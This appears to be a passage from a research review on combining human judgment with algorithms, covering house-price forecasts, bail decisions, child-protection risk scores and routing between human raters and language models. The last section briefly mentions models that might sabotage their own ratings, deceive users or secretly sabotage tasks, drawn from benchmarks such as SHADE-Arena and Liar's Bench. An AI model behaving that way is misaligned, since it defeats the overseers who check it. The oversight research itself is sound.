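|---|---|
| Nothing | $17,466 |
| One message at the start | $15,560 |
| A message at the start and a reminder on every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model by a wide margin, but neither form of prompting significantly improved accuracy overall. Among people with little experience looking at houses online, the single message increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the message made these people adjust their estimates without showing them which facts to focus on. The continuous reminders seemed to prevent this.

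The reminders did change how people reached their answers. Experienced participants had often dismissed the model, and one wrote that its predictions were no help because information was missing. With constant reminders, their estimates much more closely followed a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts.

The prompts may have made little difference because people did not need them. With only eight facts per house and feedback on 12 houses, participants in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the quality rating. About 80% mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they described their approach. A physician with hundreds of items in a patient's record could find it much harder to work out what the model lacks.

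Everyone in the experiment saw the model's predictions, so it does not show whether people did better with the model than they would have alone. All participants also had the same private context, so the experiment measures the effect of pointing that context out, not the effect of having it.

### Using the same weight for every case

Even people who have information the model lacks may not use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) report in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weight every time. This "naïve advice weighting" makes them follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable private information and not closely enough when they have none.

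Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products (the figures are invented). A manager has no information about the first product beyond the algorithm's inputs, but she misjudges the sales data and forecasts 120. For the second, she knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales, so she forecasts 140. The actual sales are 100 and 140.

| Weight on the manager's own forecast | First product: forecast and error | Second product: forecast and error |
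|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, error 0 | 100, error 40 |
| One half | 110, error 10 | 120, error 20 |
| 1 | 120, error 20 | 140, error 0 |

No constant weight is right for both products. The manager should rely on the algorithm for the first product and on her own judgment for the second. She can do this because she knows which product has the promotion, information that a rule using only the features lacks. She loses this advantage if she uses a constant weight.

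Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. As expected, participants were biased towards constant weights, and this bias increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

They tested two remedies. The first was to tell people which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked. This helped people judge when to depart from the algorithm and reduced prediction error by 25%. In a further experiment, they also tried to stop people from averaging, by encouraging them to start from the algorithm's prediction and depart from it only because of their private information. In the example, the manager would leave the first forecast at 100 and add 40 to the second. Error then fell by 34%. Because the two reductions come from separate experiments, the nine-point difference is only a rough guide to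 what the second remedy adds.

The success of the first remedy seems at odds with the results of Holstein and colleagues, who also told people what the model lacked. The feedback in Holstein's experiment may explain the difference, because it let participants find out for themselves which facts to use.

It is unclear whether physicians use the same weights for every patient. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a single weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence across all cases, so their estimate does not show whether radiologists trusted themselves more when a patient's history was especially revealing.

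### Asking for an adjustment

A hospital can also give the expert's answer to the algorithm as an input and let the algorithm do the combining. The result then depends on what the hospital asks the expert. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking for a forecast of the outcome with asking how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information the algorithm does not use.

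People make random errors when they weigh information, including information the algorithm already has. A direct forecast contains errors about both the shared data and the private information, whereas an adjustment leaves the shared data to the algorithm and so contains only errors about the private information. Asking for a forecast and asking for an adjustment would work equally well if people were perfectly consistent.

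We can see the effect in a simplified case. Let the outcome be the sum of a part that the algorithm knows exactly and a private part, U, with a variance of 1. When the algorithm receives a direct forecast, it can subtract the part it knows, which leaves U plus both kinds of random error. An adjustment gives it U plus only the errors about U. If the errors are independent and have a total variance of v, the best linear use of the answer leaves a mean squared error of v/(1 + v):

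| Variance of errors about shared data | Variance of errors about private information | Error after a direct forecast | Error after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows as people use the shared data less consistently, but it almost disappears when they use the private information very inconsistently. Ibrahim and colleagues proved results of this kind and found support for them in experiments with students and online workers.

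These experiments concerned numerical forecasts, but a hospital could try a similar approach with classification. If the model puts a patient's risk at 30%, the hospital could ask the physician how far to raise or lower that figure because of anything missing from the model's nine inputs. Her adjustment would be easier to use than a recommendation to admit, which mixes what the patient told her with her reading of the blood tests and her general caution. She would have to know what the nine inputs are, and no experiment described here has tested whether physicians can make such adjustments reliably.

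### The 2024 meta-analysis in retrospect

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI combinations do worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone. The radiology results fit this finding. The meta-analysis covers experiments from 2024 or earlier, so it reflects an earlier stage of this research.

In the radiology experiment, AI assistance had no effect on average, but it helped on some X-rays and did harm on others, and the AI's prediction was enough to tell many of these apart. A hospital that knew only the average might have dropped the AI, although the best division of work in the experiment had the AI decide about half of the cases alone.

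The same caution applies to pooling experiments in which people had private context, as Hemmer and colleagues' participants did, with experiments in which they had none. Combining humans and AI tended to help on tasks where humans already outperformed the AI. As models improve, there will be fewer such tasks, unless people have information that the models do not receive.

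## Evidence from deployed risk scores in courts and child protection

In the controlled experiments, researchers could check every answer against a standard. Courts and child protection agencies that use risk scores have records of many thousands of real decisions, but the decision often changes the outcome or prevents researchers from observing it. To find out whether people add anything to a score, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the score alone had determined each decision.

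### How a decision hides the outcome

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. They try to prevent misconduct, which means missing a court date or committing another offence that leads to an arrest. The records can't show whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

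Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12, or 15%, commit misconduct (the figures are invented). An algorithm also releases 80, made up of 70 whom the judge released and 10 whom the judge detained. Of the 70, 8 commit misconduct. If none of the other 10 would have, the algorithm's rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. The judge's rate falls between these two, so the records don't show whether the judge or the algorithm is better.

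Assuming that the 10 detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same features means assuming that the judge knew nothing else relevant about them, which is the point in question. If she detained them because of information the algorithm did not use, they were riskier than the released defendants, and the assumption makes the algorithm seem better than it is.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

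*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a method that avoids this assumption and applies it to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new arrests, and release for the rest. Judges can override it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they released 83% of defendants before trial.

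A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking will tie with it, however many people she releases. Any difference in misconduct rates comes from which defendants she releases. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a lower misconduct rate at the same release rate means better decisions.

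The method has three steps:

1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score and estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone at or below it went free. Judges work in rotating shifts, so chance largely determines who gets which case, and their defendants are alike on average. A judge who released everyone below the cut-off would reveal the rate directly. Without such a judge, plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fit a straight line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
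2. Repeat this for cut-offs that would release between just under 70% and 100% of all defendants. Joining up the results gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.
3. Subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's. Then adjust for chance variation to estimate what share of judges truly do better or worse than the algorithm.

For example, suppose judges who release 80% of the defendants below a cut-off see misconduct in 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. A line through these two points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimated misconduct rate for everyone below the cut-off is 15%.

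### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have (standard error 0.5). Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a rule that released the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with random release is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% of the judges to nearly all of them. The comparison rests on an estimate, with a standard error of one point, that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. The rate among those the judges did release was 15.9%, which implies a rate of only about 9% for the detained and would mean that the judges were detaining the safer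 people. If the true rate for all defendants were 15.7%, the rate for the detained would be about 15%, close to that of the released.

Bail may help explain how judges could do no better than chance. Judges often set bail, and a defendant who can't pay the deposit stays in jail and counts as detained, so release depends partly on money.

The algorithm is also not a strong benchmark. If everyone it recommends releasing were released, an estimated 13.8% would commit misconduct, only about one percentage point below the rate for all defendants. At such high release rates, any two rules release mostly the same people, so even a good ranking can help only a little.

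The share of judges who beat the algorithm is uncertain too. The estimate is 10% with a standard error of 6 points, which does not by itself rule out a true share close to zero. But the differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict performance in the later one. Judges predicted to do one point worse than others did 0.69 points worse on average (standard error 0.27). This is good evidence that some judges are better than others, but not that the best ones beat the algorithm.

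### How much depends on the assumptions

The method depends on near-random assignment, a line that extends reliably to 100%, and judges who are trying to prevent misconduct. Assignment looks near-random because, within the same shifts and periods, different judges had defendants who were similar on every characteristic in the data.

The line is a bigger worry. If lenient judges were also better at judging risk, they would see less misconduct than their release rates alone would lead us to expect, and the line would end too low. Angelova and colleagues found the better judges spread evenly across release rates, which makes this less likely. They also tried a version that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then allows for the best and worst possible behaviour by the remaining defendants. The main result changed little in this and other checks:

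| Version of the analysis | Judges who do worse than the algorithm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Line extended only to the most lenient judge | at least 87% | 7.7 points |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 6.1 points |
| Comparison with a more advanced algorithm | 95% | 6.0 points |

If the analysis had not used the random assignment of judges, it could only have bounded the share between 0% and 98%, using the best and worst cases for the missing outcomes.

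The more advanced algorithm uses the same inputs as the city's points system but combines them more flexibly. An estimated 10% of judges outperform the points system and 5% outperform the more advanced algorithm, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Part of the better judges' advantage over the points system may therefore come from features that the points system uses poorly.

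Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. So none of these features identifies a group of defendants for whom the typical judge should overrule the algorithm.

### What the better judges may know

To see what sets the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They counted judges as stronger if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, a generous definition that includes even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse. Even so, the stronger judges' misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker judges' averaged 3.5 points above.

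The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Their release rates were nearly identical at every level of the risk score, and they gave similar weight to each of the algorithm's inputs. For example, both were about 2 points more likely to release people charged with drug offences than the risk score alone would explain, and 13 to 15 points less likely to release people on probation or parole.

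A comparison with a model of the judges' own decisions supports the same conclusion. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group of judges to predict, from the algorithm's inputs, whom those judges would release. They then estimated the misconduct rate if that model made the decisions, again at the judges' own release rates. Such a model captures the judges' usual habits but does not include anything else they know about a defendant. The two models had almost the same misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges had lower misconduct rates than their model, and the weaker judges had higher rates than theirs.

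This suggests that the stronger judges depart from their habits for good reasons, such as private context, and that the weaker judges' departures are mostly noise. The weaker judges' habits account for only 0.7 of their 3.5 extra points of misconduct. But this evidence is weakened because Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared with the models. A judge who was merely lucky could be placed in the stronger group and would also seem to outperform her own habits.

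If the stronger judges do use private context, most of it probably doesn't come from meeting the defendant. The judges generally decide before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appears by video, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. The report includes items the algorithm does not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and a court officer's concerns. A city could turn many of these into features.

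The weaker judges seemed to misread some of these items. They were less likely than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. But when Angelova and colleagues coded the report's extra items and added them to the models of the judges' decisions, the models explained only 1.0 points of the extra misconduct under the weaker judges, up from 0.7, which left most of the gap unexplained.

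Another test examined how judges reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After a judge heard the case of someone accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts (standard error 2.2). The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Such cases are rare, and a different judge had usually released the accused person, so they give little reason to treat the next defendant as more dangerous. Across all judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants barely changed after these cases.

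In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and defendants' finances, and less weight to race. This fits the idea that they look for more relevant facts, but the sample is small and people don't always know what influences them.

Release conditions may also explain the stronger judges' results. These judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge can have a low misconduct rate without being better at predicting it. The method can't distinguish this effect from better prediction, because it assumes that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him.

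### Why the judge matters more than the features

The stronger and weaker judges override the algorithm for defendants with similar features, so a deferral rule that uses only those features can't separate good overrides from bad ones. The rule would also need to use the judge's identity. For example, a city could give more discretion to judges with a good record and ask the others to follow the algorithm.

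Those judges are hard to identify. They decided about 610 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues consider the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the stronger group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it (standard error 12), but the study tested so many characteristics that one such result could easily be due to chance.

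The records also can't show how these judges would decide without the algorithm. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compares bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. When a judge agrees with a recommendation she has already seen, her decision may therefore reflect little of her own information.

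### When the score was wrong

Child protection hotline workers face a similar choice when a caller reports that a child may be in danger. They must decide, often with limited information, whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score, calculated from county records, estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care or be reported again. If the estimated risk of foster care is high enough, the screen also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

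The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the correct one. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this error to test whether workers simply followed the displayed score. They studied 11,802 reports from after the score was introduced.

The workers did not rely only on the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that this was justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in this range. This comparison is also subject to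 selective labels, because nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated families needed services.

Workers must have used information other than the displayed score, but that information was not necessarily private context. They had the caller's account, which the score leaves out, and they could also open the county's records, which still contained the correct values. A worker who noticed a long history of earlier reports in those records was using features the score should have used. This part of the workers' advantage would disappear once the county fixed the fault. The episode is therefore better evidence that people can catch faulty inputs than that they know things the features lack.

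In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the fault did not affect families at random. They compared families with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Families whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as correctly scored families. Among investigated families, those with scores that were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. These families were evidently at greater risk than even the correct score indicated, and the workers recognized some of that additional risk. But the data don't show whether the signs were in the call or in the records.

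The flag may have influenced workers more than the score did. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 57% of families with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged families, so workers seemed to recognise some mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues compared mistakenly flagged families with similar unflagged families. The flagged families seemed more likely to be investigated and less likely to need services afterwards. Workers may therefore have relied too much on the flag, but only 41 cases had a mistaken one.

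Many of these workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they had practice reading the raw records. New workers who have always had a score might be less able to notice when it is wrong.

### Two randomised trials in child protection

A randomized trial can avoid the problem of a fault that affects some kinds of families more than others. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports one from a Colorado county, which ran between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. The trial randomized whether they could see a risk score for the family. When the score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases.

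The new allegation gave workers private context, because the score does not use it and relies mainly on the family's history with child services. A child with no history gets a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate, while a child with a long history gets a high score even if the new report describes no abuse or neglect.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025), reported a 29% reduction. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The results suggest a real benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

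The hospital records covered children whether or not the county had investigated, so the trial largely avoids selective labels. However, an investigation can protect a child, so later injuries don't directly measure how accurate the workers' predictions were.

The benefit seems to have come from better choices about which children to investigate. Teams with the score investigated about as many families as teams without it, and they did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Yet they found injuries in a larger share of the children they visited, an increase of 5 percentage points from a base of 6%. The children they decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm later, though this result was only marginally significant (p below 0.10).

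Grimon and Mills suggest that the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history and helped them think about the new allegation in light of it. The teams' notes offer some support for this, since teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, and words about timing or change, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often. If this explanation is right, the score helped workers make better use of their own information. But both groups of teams heard the allegations, so the trial measures what a score adds for workers who have private context, without measuring how much that context improves on the score alone.

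The benefits appeared almost entirely in complex cases. Grimon and Mills used three measures of complexity: uncertainty expressed in the notes, a discussion of at least 15 minutes, and a recent hospital visit for something that might indicate abuse or neglect. A deferral rule could not have used any of these at the time, because the first two are known only once workers discuss the case, and the third came from hospital records that neither the teams nor the score's developers had.

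In a second trial, the score did change how the agency treated the children at the highest predicted risk. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records. With the score, more of these children went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. The number of later reports of abuse or neglect fell.

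These results suggest that supervisors had been missing some risk that was visible in the data. They are weak evidence about private context, since a supervisor who just followed the score for the highest-risk children could have produced the same pattern. Later reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling, and because a child in foster care is no longer in the home where the earlier problem arose. In the Colorado trial, later reports did not change significantly even though hospital visits for harm fell.

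### Why the trials do not show that workers beat the score

Both trials compared people who had a score with people who did not. Complementarity also requires the people with a score to do better than the score alone, and neither trial let the score decide. The two possibilities in this invented example would produce the same trial result:

| Who decides | Children harmed per 1,000, first possibility | Children harmed per 1,000, second possibility |
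|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 20 | 20 |
| Workers with the score | 16 | 16 |
| Score alone | 14 | 18 |

In both cases, giving workers the score prevents harm to 4 children in 1,000. In the first case, the county would do even better by letting the score decide, while in the second, workers using the score do better than either alone. The trial provides data for only the first two rows.

Grimon and Mills tried to estimate what would have happened if the score alone had decided which children to investigate. They took the children whose teams did not see a score and supposed that the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores, about the same share as the workers investigated. Where the workers had made the same choice as the score, Grimon and Mills used the real outcome. For children whom only the workers chose, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no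 harm. For children whom only the score would have chosen, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

These assumptions favour the score so much that it cannot do worse than the workers alone. Workers with the score still did slightly better than this imagined rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two were about equal only if a visit has an implausibly large benefit. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the score together would outperform automation. This is plausible, since the real rule would probably do worse than the imagined one, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

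They also asked whether the county should require an investigation for every child with the top score of 20. Among top-scoring children the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams did not have the score, but only 0.1 above average when they did (p = 0.07 for the difference). Workers with the score already seemed to be finding most of the children the requirement would protect.

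The method from the bail study could not easily settle the matter, because workers were not randomly assigned to teams. A trial in which decisions followed the score was not an option either, since the law sometimes requires an investigation regardless of the score. Even if workers outperformed this score, they might not outperform a model that took the new allegation as input. Much of the information that workers had and the score lacked was already in writing, but the developers could not use the text of the reports because the county did not upload it to the state's servers, where the score ran.

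## Routing between human raters and language models in AI oversight

Developers of language models use human judgment to train and check their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or grade a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Errors are easier to miss in longer and more technical answers, and when raters miss them, training can reward answers that only look good. A second model can do the rating, but it may share the first one's blind spots. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) add in *Human-AI Complementarity* that a capable model might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Safety researchers therefore want to know which answers people judge better than a model does, so they can send those to people and leave the rest to the model.

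Sampura Research, a nonprofit started by former Google DeepMind staff, works on this problem with an initial $11 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. It expects that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks. One reader of its announcement objected that better judges would help developers make models more capable as well as safer.

Here the features X are the text of a question or conversation, M is the rater's verdict, and Y is a reference answer. The raters had little private context U, because they were members of the public recruited through the website Prolific and were given much the same text as the model. They could often search the web, but so could several of the models. When a rater beats the model, the model has usually made a mistake it could have avoided with the inputs it had. These studies therefore mainly test whether anyone can find the inputs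 on which people do better. They provide little evidence about the value of knowledge like a physician's.

### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the reference.

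The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict, a measure called self-consistency.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about five raters was right on 80.6% of the sentences. The routing rule kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote otherwise. The majority vote decided 280 sentences and was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more sentences judged correctly than with the AI alone.

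The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too high. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance alone.

### A smaller gain on more varied tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar rules on 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, long reading passages, logic puzzles and questions that require a web search. Three of the sources contained conversations or records in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone or pursuing a hidden goal. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times, and 420 people provided the unassisted human ratings.

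The researchers left one source of questions out of the routing experiments because the model was already right on 98.3% of them. They fitted the rules on 40% of the other items and tested them on the remaining 952. On those 952, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. This implies that the model was right and the raters wrong on roughly 28%, so when only one of the two was right, it was the raters about one time in four.

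The best routing rule scored 69.3%, four more correct answers than the model gave alone. Three of the four were on web-search questions and one was on a graduate-level science question. The rules kept the model's answer on at least 93% of items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true effect could be zero or somewhat larger.

### Calibration and the ability to spot errors

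A confidence score can be well calibrated and still useless for routing. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 errors from the correct answers. Another model might assign 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. That model is badly overconfident about its errors, but routing every answer below 97% to a human rater would catch all of them.

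AUROC measures this second ability, called discrimination, by how often the model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one. The first model in the example scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores 1. The usual recalibration methods stretch or compress the confidence scale without reversing the order of the answers, so they can repair the second model's confidence but not the first's.

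Xu and colleagues compared 39 measures of GPT-5-mini's confidence, based on the confidence it stated, how much its 20 answers agreed, or both. The best AUROC was 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 questions, but only 0.52 on the 306 deception items. The model was wrong on about 71 of the deception items, which gives that AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. Confidence may therefore still carry a weak signal on these items, but it was clearly much less useful than on the mixed set.

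Part of the 0.81 may come from telling easy sources from hard ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, avoid this by calculating AUROC within each source and then averaging. They trained a small add-on to another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict whether the model's answer was right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. On two of Xu and colleagues' three deception sources, its AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for self-consistency. The lack of signal in GPT-5-mini's confidence may therefore be due more to how the researchers measured confidence than to the tasks.

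Self-consistency did badly there because the model often repeated its mistakes. In one of these sources, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its assigned task. Qwen gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the SHADE-Arena items, so agreement between its answers could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on those items.

### 260 configurations, little gain

The main study by Shi and colleagues is larger, with 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 raters. It focuses on tasks relevant to AI safety, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, so there would be errors to correct. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

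The majority vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so an oracle router that always chose the correct answer when either had it would reach 78.0%. Correctness correlated at about 0.41 between the raters and each model and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so the raters' errors overlapped less with either model's than the two models' errors did with each other.

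An oracle's score can be high even if one source is only guessing, as with the coin-tossing expert earlier. Each item in the Attune dataset contains two replies from an AI assistant, and the task is to pick the one the original user preferred. On the test items, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time, the raters 46.1% and the oracle 70.4%. Replacing the raters with a coin toss would have raised the oracle's score to about 77%. The original users had private context from the earlier conversation, which neither the raters nor the models saw.

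Shi and colleagues then tested routing with four measures of model confidence: the model's stated confidence, self-consistency over five answers, and two measures of how widely the answers were spread. They used each measure raw or recalibrated. To route, they chose the more confident source, deferred to the human when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, or used a regression on both sources' confidence to predict which would be right.

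This gave 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each, the researchers used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the comparison in favour of routing. Even so, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Stated confidence predicted errors to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, but not well enough for routing to beat the better single source on average.

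The comparison is demanding, because the better source differs between datasets and a developer may not know in advance which it is. On all 3,163 test items, the regression rule with Sonnet and unassisted raters scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for the oracle. The gain over Sonnet alone is statistically significant but less than a tenth of the oracle's. It comes to about 29 items. The two datasets of factual questions account for about 30, and gains and losses across the other six nearly cancelled out. With Gemini, the same method never chose the raters, so it missed all 418 items that only they got right.

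Across the three studies, confidence-based routing has worked best on factual questions. The studies are not independent, because Rishub Jain, who now works at Sampura Research, helped lead all three. But he has good reason to hope that routing works, which makes the weak results of the two later studies more credible.

### Where the raters were better

Each question in CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, offers four answers, and more than one may be true. When Sonnet and the raters disagreed, the number of answers Sonnet had marked as true helped predict which of them was right. Where Sonnet had marked more than one, the raters were right on 96 questions and Sonnet on 23. Where it had marked exactly one, the raters were right on 20 and Sonnet on 133.

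A rule that deferred only in the first case would have gotten 73 more questions right, a gain of about 6 points on this dataset. But 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer, so a developer could probably get much of the same gain without raters by telling Sonnet to expect one.

In another dataset, Liar's Bench, raters judge whether an AI's last message is deceptive. In one group of items, a trading agent that has received an insider tip reports to its manager. When the raters and Sonnet disagreed on these items, the raters were right 31 times and Sonnet 6 times. The items are recognisable from their text, so a deferral rule could route them to raters. But the raters' advantage came entirely from honest reports that Sonnet wrongly called deceptive. Sonnet was right in all four disagreements about deceptive reports, so the raters' advantage could disappear in a setting with more deception.

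The household-robot tasks are harder to route. For tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the raters correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. Among the safe instructions, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that the raters refused, and the raters correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. The raters were more cautious, like the emergency physicians, but sending them only the unsafe instructions would require first identifying which ones are unsafe.

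### Routing from the question alone

The most direct way to test whether features can identify these inputs is to choose between the human rater and the language model before either has answered. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, can make this choice. A question-only probe uses the activations after the model has processed the question but before it has started to answer.

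Such probes can predict whether a model will succeed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained them on trivia questions for three families of open models. The probes also worked on other kinds of factual questions and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Prediction can be harder when a model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for one model at high reasoning effort, and a small neural network using the same activations had 0.76.

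These probes estimate only the model's accuracy, but a deferral rule also needs the rater's. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a question-only probe on Qwen3.5-9B to predict the rater's advantage over the model. They fitted it on 794 questions with known outcomes for both sources. The table gives its accuracy on new questions, in percent:

| Dataset and task | Questions | Qwen | Raters | Probe chooses | Oracle |
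|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune: which reply did the user prefer? | 412 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 45.1 | 62.1 |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 56.7 |
| CulturalBench: cultural knowledge | 1,212 | 61.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
| FACTS: web-search questions | 240 | 7.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Liar's Bench: is the message deceptive? | 371 | 36.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Diff-Aware: bias and fairness | 58 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 44.8 | 65.5 |
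| SafeAgentBench: should the robot refuse? | 511 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| SHADE-Arena: is the agent sabotaging its task? | 105 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 83.8 |

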